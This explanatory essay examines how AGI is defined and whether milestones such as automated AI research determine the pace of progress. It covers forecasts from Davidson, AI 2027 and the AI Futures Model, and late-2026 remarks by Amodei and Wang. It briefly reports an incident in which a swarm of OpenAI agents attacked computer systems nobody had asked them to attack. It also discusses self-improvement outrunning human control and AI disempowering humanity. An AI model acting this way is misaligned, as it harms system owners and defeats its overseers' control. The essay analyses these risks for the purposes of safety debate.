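# Do AGI Milestones Determine the Pace of AI Progress, Deployment and Risk?

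## What AGI milestones are and what they might determine

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, as opposed to "narrow" AI that does one job, such as filtering spam or detecting card fraud. Several leading AI companies say their purpose is to build AGI. Forecasters publish dates for it, companies have written it into contracts, and people often begin arguments about jobs, growth and danger with "once AGI arrives". They all treat AGI as a milestone, meaning a defined level of AI capability, or of AI's role in the world, whose arrival they consider especially important.

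AGI is difficult to define. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, gives an overview of definitions in *AGI*. The earliest comes from a 1997 paper on international security and covered systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg popularised the term in the early 2000s, partly because Goertzel wanted a title for a book, according to the writer Jasmine Sun in jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel's AGI had to have some self-understanding and control over itself. Most later definitions are based on the machine's performance rather than its inner life, which Sun sees as a long drift towards what people can measure, sell and achieve.

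### What counts as AGI

Economic definitions of AGI compare systems with humans at paid work. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is hard to apply because "most" could refer to hours, wages or job titles. Economically valuable work also includes nursing and plumbing, so a system without a body might not qualify however well it reasons. METR avoids this problem by counting only non-physical work, done at expert level and including projects that last months. Other definitions use financial or economic results instead. Sun, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion in profits. METR also lists a definition based on world GDP growth of 10%.

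Cognitive definitions compare AI's abilities with those of humans, without reference to the labour market. Google DeepMind defines AGI as "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, requires all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner includes both in a list of rival definitions. A system whose only serious weakness was remembering last month's conversations could meet the company's definition but not Hassabis's. In 2023, DeepMind researchers also proposed treating AGI as a matter of degree, with five levels ranging from "Emerging", on a par with unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman", better than every skilled person.

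François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, thinks lists of tasks are the wrong way to define AGI, because a model can master ordinary tasks by memorising enough examples. He defines AGI as "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data", and so would judge a system by how much experience it needs before it can do something new. An AI that could do every current office job only after training on vast numbers of examples of each could meet an economic definition of AGI but fail this one.

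Surveys of researchers use their own terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about two of them. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". They set a far higher bar than OpenAI's definition because they replace "most" with "every" and require machines to be cheaper as well as better.

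Metaculus, a website on which people forecast events and earn points for accuracy, needs a definition that a referee can check. In Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, the definition consists of four feats that a typical college-educated person could manage with ease:

- passing a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from human in conversation, at the standard of the Loebner Prize's silver award;
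- scoring at least 90% on Winograd schemas, short sentences whose pronouns a reader can resolve only with common sense;
- reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten past papers in the training data;
- learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and exploring all 24 of its rooms on less than 100 hours of play.

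A single unified system has to do all four, which rules out a collection of specialised programs joined together. It must be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an exam question. If people dispute a claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. Metaculus later renamed the question, which is now Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*. Anthony is the author's username. The word "weakly" indicates that a system could pass and still fall short of what most people mean by AGI.

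### Why the definitions come apart

A forecaster's choice of AGI definition matters because AI has been jagged, performing above human level at some tasks and poorly at others that people find easy. Sun's example is that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letters "r" in "strawberry". If AI's abilities rose more or less together, as a child's do, one system would meet all the definitions within a short time.

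The Metaculus question shows the same thing on a small scale. By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes on AI, counted three of the four feats as done, with only the Atari game remaining, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited OpenAI's GPT-3 (released in 2020) with the Winograd schemas, GPT-4 (2023) with the SAT and GPT-4.5 (2025) with the Turing test. This count is informal and reported by a weak source, and it combines the results of three models when the question requires a single system. Still, few people would have guessed in 2020 that AI would pass the Turing test before it met the goal for a video game from 1984.

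*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, describes one attempt to measure this unevenness. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues took a well-educated adult as the standard and adapted psychological tests from ten domains of human cognition. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. An average like this hides what matters most to a user, which is how well the model does each kind of task. A model that scores 57% may be superb at mathematics but useless for work that depends on remembering what a client said months ago.

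An AI system can count as AGI under one definition but not another, and different definitions may be met years apart. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in October 2027 and, on a stricter question, a "general AI system" in June 2033.

In a 2026 essay, Toner argues from this that people should stop using the term for most purposes. She describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas with no single point at its centre. This vagueness did no harm when every existing system was narrow, because a rough direction was all the term needed to convey. Today's systems are past some people's definitions and well short of others', so one speaker may mean a chatbot with web search while another means an AI that could run civilisation without people. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful as early as November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was below human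 level in most ways but plainly general in a way earlier systems were not. People have since announced the arrival of AGI several times. Most recently, in September 2026, OpenAI's president hinted that the company's new model Astra might open the AGI era, according to Insider.gr, relaying Bloomberg.

She would replace the word with different terms depending on what the speaker means. Someone who only means that AI still has a long way to rise can say so, or can say "superintelligence", which is just as fuzzy but still far enough away to serve as a direction. Someone who predicts a break with the past should name the milestone they expect to cause it and explain why. Her candidates are fully automated AI research, which could set off runaway improvement; AI as adaptable as people, which could permanently eliminate jobs; AI that no longer needs humans for energy or chips, and could therefore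 do without them; and AI with moral status, which would change how people ought to treat it.

This is good advice, because a named mechanism gives other people something to test, but following it will not end the disagreement. "Fully automated" is also vague if humans still choose the research questions. Researchers disagree even when they are given the same definition. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI for them as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. The sample is small, and "a wide range" is itself open to interpretation. But Sarma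 and colleagues also find substantial disagreement among people who share definitions, training and data, so differing definitions can explain only part of the dispute.

### From capability to social change

People who agree on a definition of AGI may still look for it in different places, such as a laboratory, an office or the national statistics. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. Capability begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment begins when the ability has become part of widely used products and routines, before it has any broad effect on society. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states become measurable on a significant scale.

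Bookkeeping illustrates the difference between capability, deployment and transformation. At the capability stage, one model at one company can take a small firm's invoices, bank statements and payroll, post the entries, chase missing receipts and close the month with no more errors than a competent person makes. Outsiders may not know this, and the company itself may be unsure, because a test on tidy sample accounts is weak evidence of how the model will handle a builder's crumpled receipts. Deployment comes when accounting-software suppliers sell the function, their customers give it access to the bank account and someone has settled who is responsible for a wrong tax return. Most bookkeepers may still have their jobs at this stage, with some of them checking the machine's entries. Transformation begins when the number of bookkeepers, their pay or the price of their service has changed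 enough to show up in statistics.

"AI can now do bookkeeping" could refer to any point in that story, and experts often confuse these points. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability, while economists tend to forecast transformation. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can both be right. People disagree about how long the gaps last. American factories took decades to gain much productivity from electricity, but a software company can send a new ability to millions of users overnight.

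Who should monitor AI also depends on the stage. A model that can break into computer networks is a hazard from the day it exists, even if it is never released, so safety measures have to be based on what models can do. Labour ministries have more time and can act on what they observe in the job market.

RAND discloses that language models did the primary drafting of its report, while its researchers directed, checked and revised the text. The report's survey dates match those of Grace and colleagues, but two of its descriptions of their questions do not. It says FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents that deployment was not required. It also describes their HLMI question as being about doing most human professions as well as a typical human. That wording comes from an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, and it sets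 a much lower bar than "every task".

The first error matters because it would explain a puzzling gap between the forecasts for HLMI and FAOL. As worded, both terms refer to capability, and the two events should fall close together, since a job consists largely of tasks. Yet respondents in 2023 gave HLMI an even chance by 2047 and FAOL only by 2116, and the gap was still 56 years in the following round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If FAOL meant deployment, those decades would be the experts' estimate of how long society takes to adopt what laboratories invent. Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers differ so much. Some respondents may have considered adoption despite the instruction. Others may have become more cautious because the FAOL questions began with particular occupations, such as surgeon and truck driver. Or the answers may differ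 because only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The gap should therefore not be cited as a forecast of slow adoption.

### Cause, sign and trigger

To say that a milestone "determines" what follows can mean that it causes it, that it is a sign of it, or that it triggers a response people have agreed on in advance. Heavy rain in the hills causes a flood, while a rising gauge upstream is only a sign that the flood is coming. If the council has resolved to close the bridge when the river reaches four metres, that level is a trigger for the closure.

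The strongest claim is that reaching a milestone directly speeds up AI progress, because AI systems that can do research would produce better systems sooner than people would. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that within a few years, research done by AI systems on AI will be "the determining factor of the pace of progress".

Chollet's newest test, ARC-AGI-3, serves as a sign of progress. It consists of game-like puzzles whose rules the AI must work out as it plays. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* called it a possible "canary in the coalmine". Nobody expects solving the puzzles to speed up research or put anyone out of work, but Chollet claimed that a rapid rise in scores would reflect real progress towards AGI. When the test was released in March 2026, the best models scored below 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% under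 standard conditions, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

OpenAI's charter contains a trigger in the form of a promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with the right values that came close to AGI first. A typical condition would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so the promise depends on a forecast of AGI and would take effect before AGI existed. Such a trigger lasts only as long as the company is willing to honour it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI or repeat the promise. Contracts are more binding, but they can create an incentive to declare AGI early. Many observers suspected that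 OpenAI had this incentive under the agreement that Sun describes, because a declaration of AGI would have ended Microsoft's right to use OpenAI's technology. Several AI developers have also promised stronger safeguards at set capability levels, which refer to particular dangerous skills and do not mention general intelligence.

A person can accept one of these readings and reject the others. An economist who thinks that progress comes from steady growth in chips, data and money may follow ARC-AGI-3 closely as a measure of how far AI has come, but deny that anything speeds up when a model passes it. A lawyer working on the Microsoft contract had to care about the $100 billion threshold, even if they didn't expect the technology to behave differently once it was crossed. Someone convinced that automated research will accelerate AI may expect no public sign of it, because the work would happen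 inside companies. Sarma and colleagues warn that outsiders would then have to infer the degree of automation from indirect signals, which they consider far less reliable than monitoring by the companies themselves.

Each reading also needs different evidence. Calling a milestone a cause requires a mechanism and some reason to think that the change would not have happened anyway. Trusting it as a sign requires a record of it coming before the event on earlier occasions, and no test has such a record for AGI. Calling it a trigger requires reading the document and judging whether the parties will keep to it.

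Most writers on the subject hold one of three views. The first is that automating AI research is the decisive milestone, because AI that improves AI would itself speed up every later advance. The second is that no capability threshold brings sudden change, because abilities arrive bit by bit and institutions absorb them at their own speed. Sun leans toward this view when she writes that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons, which a country either has or does not have. The third is that thresholds exist but the important ones are not AGI. They might instead be AI that can supply its own energy and chips, or a single dangerous skill that could appear well before general intelligence.

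## The view that automating AI research is the decisive milestone

People who hold this view expect AI that can do AI research to speed up every later advance in AI, so they care more about when it arrives than about when AGI does. The mathematician I. J. Good made this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), before the term AGI existed.

### Good's argument and its modern form

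Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He opens his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building one early.

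Good's definition is much broader than his argument requires. A machine that was bad at poetry, law and diplomacy could still set off an intelligence explosion if it was good enough at designing machines. Modern versions of the argument therefore drop most of the definition and focus on AI research.

Proponents of this view assume that AI can learn to do AI research. Researchers think of an experiment, write the code, run it and interpret the results, nearly all of it at a computer. In *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of how superintelligence might arrive, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) expect companies to automate this work early because they have a strong incentive, the data is easy to get, and the work is mental rather than physical. Erdil and Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch, argue instead that AI research requires so many different abilities that machines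 may take over ordinary jobs first.

A company can also copy a trained system and run the copies fast, which it cannot do with a scientist. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a leading company in 2027 with computing power equal to ten million of Nvidia's H100 chips. They estimate that it could use 5% of that power to run about 200,000 copies of an automated researcher, which would do the same amount of work as 50,000 of the best human researchers working at 30 times normal speed.

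This labour is useful only if more research produces better AI. Companies improve AI partly by using more computing power, or "compute", and partly by improving software, which includes algorithms and training data. Davidson and Houlden assume in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that each accounts for half of recent progress. People who hold this view focus on software because a company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, while a better chip design has to wait for factories to produce the chips. Software research still needs compute, though, to test ideas.

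The last premise is that the improved AI does the next round of research. If new software halves the compute that each automated researcher needs, the company can run twice as many on the same chips and use them to look for the next improvement. Davidson and Houlden simulate this loop with a fixed stock of compute. Even with the loop running, progress can slow down if each improvement takes much more effort to find than the last, so Good was too confident that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Whether progress speeds up depends largely on the returns to research, meaning how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

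### Davidson's takeoff model

Takeoff usually means the period between roughly human-level AI and far more capable AI. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures an earlier period, from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year if they prioritised them.

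He chose this stretch because he thinks people disagree most about how quickly AI will go from being hugely valuable but below human level to matching people at everything. Measuring only from human level onward would also miss much of the danger, since he believes AI at the end of this stretch could very likely disempower humanity permanently. He admits that the 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as driverless cars, could be enough to reach 5%, and at 50% AI might already be transforming the world. AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, because output is about $100 trillion and roughly half of it pays for human labour.

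Davidson then treats the problem as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI, meaning the amount of computing multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so algorithms that are twice as good count as twice as many chips. His best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed depends on how fast companies improve their algorithms, get more computing for each dollar and increase spending on their largest training runs.

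Davidson's rough calculation, which ignores help from AI, gives about eight years. A fuller simulation, still with human effort alone, gives about twelve because it includes more bottlenecks. When he lets AI take over tasks in research and the wider economy as it improves, the same scenario takes about five years. He then runs the simulation many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he considers plausible, and the median is about three years.

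His personal estimate was also three years, with a 10% chance of less than four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He expected the step from AGI to superintelligence to take less than a year. He reasoned that software efficiency was already doubling about once a year, and that AGI would multiply the effort going into software research more than tenfold.

In Davidson's results, the strongest support for this view is the fall from twelve years to five, because the two runs differ only in whether AI contributes to the work. But automating AI research does not account for the whole fall. In the model, AI also automates chip research, and spending on training rises as the economy gets richer.

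Davidson assumes that abilities improve continuously with research effort, so his model has no single moment at which everything changes. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still very steep. Progress speeds up as more work is automated, and much of the speed-up could come before AI matches people at everything. When Davidson allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work, AI may already be doing most AI research tasks by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the general economy.

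### The chain of milestones in AI 2027

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the same process into named steps. They estimate how long people would need to get from each step to the next without help from AI or an increase in training compute. They then divide that time by a "progress multiplier", which is how many times faster AI makes software research. If a company using AI does in one week what would otherwise take it five, the multiplier is 5.

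| Milestone | What the system can do | Progress multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Forecast time with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and in many copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All the work of the best human AI researcher, but faster and in many copies | 25 | 19 years | 0.3 years |
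| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research at a level vastly above the best human | 250 | 95 years | 0.16 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task at a level vastly above the best human | 2,000 | (end of chain) | (end of chain) |

The times in the table are medians. Nineteen years of human work would take about nine months at 25 times normal speed and about four weeks at 250 times. The speed rises from 25 to 250 times normal as the work proceeds, and the simulation gives a median of just under four months. The median time from superhuman coder to superintelligence is about a year.

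Kokotajlo and Lifland reach the multiplier of 5 by considering how a superhuman coder would change a research team's work. Programming might go about a hundred times faster, but the team would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. The two therefore look for ways such fast programming could help the company use its chips better. The company could concentrate its compute on the most promising project (a speed-up of 1.5 to 3 times), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2) and design more elaborate tests (1.1 to 1.5). They lower the estimate slightly because copies of one system share the same blind spots. The result is 5.8, which they round down to 5 and call a guess.

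Kokotajlo and Lifland tried the same method on the superhuman AI researcher and got 417, which they rejected because it "feels too high". They relied instead on two calculations based on surveys. The first started with human researchers working 30 times faster. These researchers would have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, so Kokotajlo and Lifland cut the gain to 7 times. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the company's best, then reduced the result for lack of diversity, and reached 26. The second started with a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, whose answers about a similar scenario averaged about 5 times. Adjusting for software progress alone doubled this figure, and making everyone as good as the best again multiplied it by 2.5, giving 24.

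Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two calculations agreed so closely and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5. That factor comes from eight friends of theirs who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The friends' median estimate was that research would go 6.25 times faster if everyone at their company were as good as the best person rather than the median one. The figure for working with less compute is also weakly supported, since it relies on an informal poll of six AI safety researchers.

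The later multipliers depend on "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results. The eight friends estimated the gap in taste alone between median and best researchers at 3.25 times. A superintelligent AI researcher is defined as two such gaps above the best human. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply by another 8 after allowing for diminishing returns.

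Their estimates of human working time come from similar reasoning. They suppose that reaching an automated researcher of median ability would take 10 years' worth of research and reaching the best human level another 5, which increases the total by half. A jump twice as large would increase the total by half twice, from 15 years to about 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

Hardly any of the inputs to this arithmetic are measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, and their ranges are wide. They give 80% odds that superintelligence arrives between three months after the superhuman coder and some time after 2100. They also consulted professional forecasters at the firm FutureSearch, who expected the first step to take about six months and the second about a year. The multipliers are best read as Kokotajlo and Lifland's reasoned beliefs.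 Anyone who thinks that experiments limit research more than the two assume can use a lower multiplier, which stretches the forecast from one year to several.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced this forecast in December 2025 with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which moved their expected date for full coding automation back by several years. The new chain has five milestones:

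- an Automated Coder can replace the whole coding staff of a company trying to build AGI, using 5% of its compute;
- a Superhuman AI Researcher also matches the top human researcher's taste and makes all human AI researchers obsolete;
- a Superintelligent AI Researcher is as far above the top human researcher as two of the gaps between the top and the median researcher;
- a Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the model takes to mean that it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States;
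- an Artificial Superintelligence is above the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Some milestones keep their names from AI 2027 but have easier requirements. For example, a Superhuman AI Researcher no longer has to be 30 times faster and 30 times more numerous than the people it replaces.

AI Futures Project's model calculates the speed-up as it runs, from the amount of coding labour, the quality of the AI's research taste and the compute available for experiments, rather than assigning a multiplier to each milestone. While AI is automating coding, the model mainly follows the trend in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of programming tasks AI can complete. After that, research taste matters most. When a company is short of compute for experiments, adding coders helps less and less, but choosing better experiments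 gets more from the compute it has. AI Futures Project estimated how fast taste will improve from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability on other measures.

The new model gives a lower chance of an intelligence explosion. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before if only research taste is improving. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the others, growth in compute can still lead to superintelligence, but in some of them the explosion stalls until more chips arrive. Lifland gives a 30% chance that superintelligence comes within a year of the Automated Coder and a 60% chance within three years. Both figures are higher than the model's, partly because the model leaves out AI's help in designing and making chips. Kokotajlo trusts the model's takeoff forecasts less than its dates, because so few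 people have studied how an intelligence explosion would work.

### Why forecasters date this milestone instead of AGI

If this view is right, AI progress in every field depends on AI research. A company that wants its model to be better at law, biology or controlling robots needs better training methods or more compute, and automated researchers would supply the methods for all three. Improving a model in one of those fields does much less for the others. For example, a model that could do every lawyer's job would change the legal profession, but it would not find a better way to train the next model.

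This view assumes that skill at AI research will turn into skill at everything else. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect many research skills to transfer to other fields, so they estimate that the step from AI research to all cognitive tasks is only about half as large as the step from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The AI Futures Project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The assumption is reasonable for work in which a computer can check the answers, since automated researchers could quickly build training exercises for it. It is weaker for work such as managing a hospital ward, where good practice takes months to show results and little of it is written down.

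AI Futures Project says that it has "basically" abandoned the term AGI in its work, except as a loose name for the whole group of milestones. In its model, the milestone closest to most definitions of AGI, the Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI, is part of the explosion that begins once human AI researchers are obsolete. If automating AI research causes the acceleration, AGI is one of the results, and a forecast of AGI would give too late a date to anyone who wanted to prepare. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) instead estimates when a leading company will develop a superhuman coder internally, because its forecasters expect progress to speed up substantially at that point.

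Others who do not share all of these beliefs also focus on the automation of AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) forecasts when AI research and development will be almost fully automated, but not what will follow. Sarma and colleagues call AI's acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that planners who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

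These forecasts are hard to compare because they predict different milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher would choose which experiments to run, a task that an Automated Coder leaves to people. METR's model treats coding and research taste as a single skill, so its 99% figure does not correspond exactly to either milestone.

### Statements by AI company leaders in late 2026

By autumn 2026, the leaders of some AI companies were saying publicly that AI had begun to speed up its own development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He said that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" across the industry and could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.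 His other reason for concern was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei was using "recursive self-improvement" loosely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines the term as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet". In a sequel on 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei himself distinguished using AI as an aid to development from full self-improvement, in which AI builds its successor without human participation, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to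 put 'speed limit' on AI*, relaying Reuters, reports that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

Amodei's proposed "speed limit" follows from the argument about the loop. The law would require a company that had built a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next ones, except for safety work. Anthropic adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei benefits if people believe his company's products are powerful, so his account of the acceleration needs outside confirmation. The delay is better evidence that he is sincere, because it sets Anthropic back against its competitors.

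Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar prediction in November. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote in a post that A News reported. He thought AI systems might soon do AI research without people and prove "clearly superhuman" at self-improvement, and he doubted that people could stay in control if nobody constrained the process. He was responding to an Anthropic researcher's claim to have used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A News reported the claim but mentioned no independent check of the proof.

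Wang reasoned that if AI could help to solve a problem that hard, the main constraints left would be specialised knowledge, technical infrastructure and experimentation. Those constraints are large in AI research. An AI researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without an experiment. Even a correct proof would therefore be stronger evidence of AI's reasoning than of its research taste, or of how much it could achieve with a limited supply of chips.

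People who agree that automating AI research is the decisive milestone can still disagree about how to respond. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, and thinks slower development can make the risks manageable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied that companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, far longer than the American lead over China would allow. He would have companies resume only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

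## The view that no capability threshold brings sudden change

Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue in *AGI is not a milestone* (AI as Normal Technology, May 2025) that no level of AI capability will bring sudden effects. They think businesses, governments and safety researchers would have no reason to change their plans if a company announced that it had built AGI. Amodei and Lifland, by contrast, both expect what AI companies build to change the outside world soon afterwards, though they disagree about how fast those companies should go.

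*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes this argument at length. It compares AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor. It predicts that AI will keep improving and will transform work over several decades. According to a guide published in September 2025 in the newsletter of the same name, a disappointing model is not evidence for this view and a breakthrough is not evidence against it, because the view predicts slow effects even if capabilities rise quickly.

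### The contrast with the atomic bomb

People often compare the race for AGI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first nuclear weapons. Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb made sense as a milestone because the explosion showed everyone involved that it worked, and because its effects were immediate. It helped to end the Second World War quickly and then changed relations between states. They don't expect AGI to be clearly recognisable when it arrives or to have immediate effects.

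Their example of the first difference is o3, a model OpenAI released in April 2025. The economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement at best. Narayanan and Kapoor then imagine a future system with the same design but far more skill at finding information and running code. It would meet some definitions of AGI, and it could even play superhuman chess by downloading a chess program. But it could not learn from experience without retraining, so after one user taught it to use a new software library, the next user would have to teach it again. They expect it would fail badly at many real tasks. Informed people could disagree for years about whether such a system was AGI.

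This is a good reason not to use AGI as a trigger, since the parties to an agreement could never be sure when to act. It is weaker evidence that AGI would not cause sudden change, since automated research could have large effects even if it were hidden. Narayanan and Kapoor also go too far when they say an announcement of AGI would have no implications for businesses, since it would have had legal implications under OpenAI's old agreement with Microsoft.

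The second difference depends on who has to use the technology. The bomb needed only one user, the American military, which already had aircraft to carry it and dropped it on a city three weeks after the first test. AI can change the economy only if millions of people work differently, but one organisation can use it for a cyberattack or a weapon on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI, the case most like the bomb, out of their analysis, so their contrast is more convincing about the economy than about security.

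### From invention to impact

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its effects into four stages. Researchers improve the models, companies build products with them, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does little to remove those on the later stages.

Electricity is their main historical example. Factory owners gained little at first, when they replaced their steam engines with electric power and changed nothing else. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and managing workers. The benefits showed up in productivity statistics about 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

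Building a reliable product can also take a long time. Epic, a health-software company, sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In real hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. Developers often discover such problems only once a product is in use, so they have to expand its use slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned to play chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades of practice because developers could not let them learn through millions of crashes. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so AI developers may have to repeat this learning in each industry or even each firm.

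Narayanan gave more recent evidence in a July 2026 keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). An AI agent with 70% accuracy might do the same 70% of tasks correctly every time, in which case a business could safely give it those tasks. Or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, which would make it much less useful. His team measured this consistency and other aspects of reliability, such as whether an agent can detect its own failures, in models released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply over that time, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

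If the later stages are slow, a system that meets an economic definition of AGI will not put most people out of work at once. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people would move to other tasks in the meantime. When machines make a task cheap, it loses much of its economic value, so the tasks that count as "most economically valuable work" change.

They are not even sure that AGI would eventually produce very fast growth. They expect the slowest sectors to hold back the rest, and point out that annual growth during the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3%. They also doubt that invention alone would be enough, since the Roman Empire had steam power but no industrial revolution. In a related criticism, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi complain in *AI as Social Technology* (2026) that some writers treat AGI as a philosopher's stone that will fix everything wrong with human institutions.

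The comparison with electricity is imperfect because a dynamo could not help anyone redesign a factory, whereas AI can write the code that connects it to a firm's systems, train the staff and suggest how to reorganise their work. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replied directly to the longer essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which disputes the essay's claim that advanced AI would spread slowly. AI's help would probably shorten the stages that depend on labour and expertise, but it would do less to speed up a regulator's approval, win a customer's trust or settle a dispute over who pays for mistakes.

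### Whether it matters who is first

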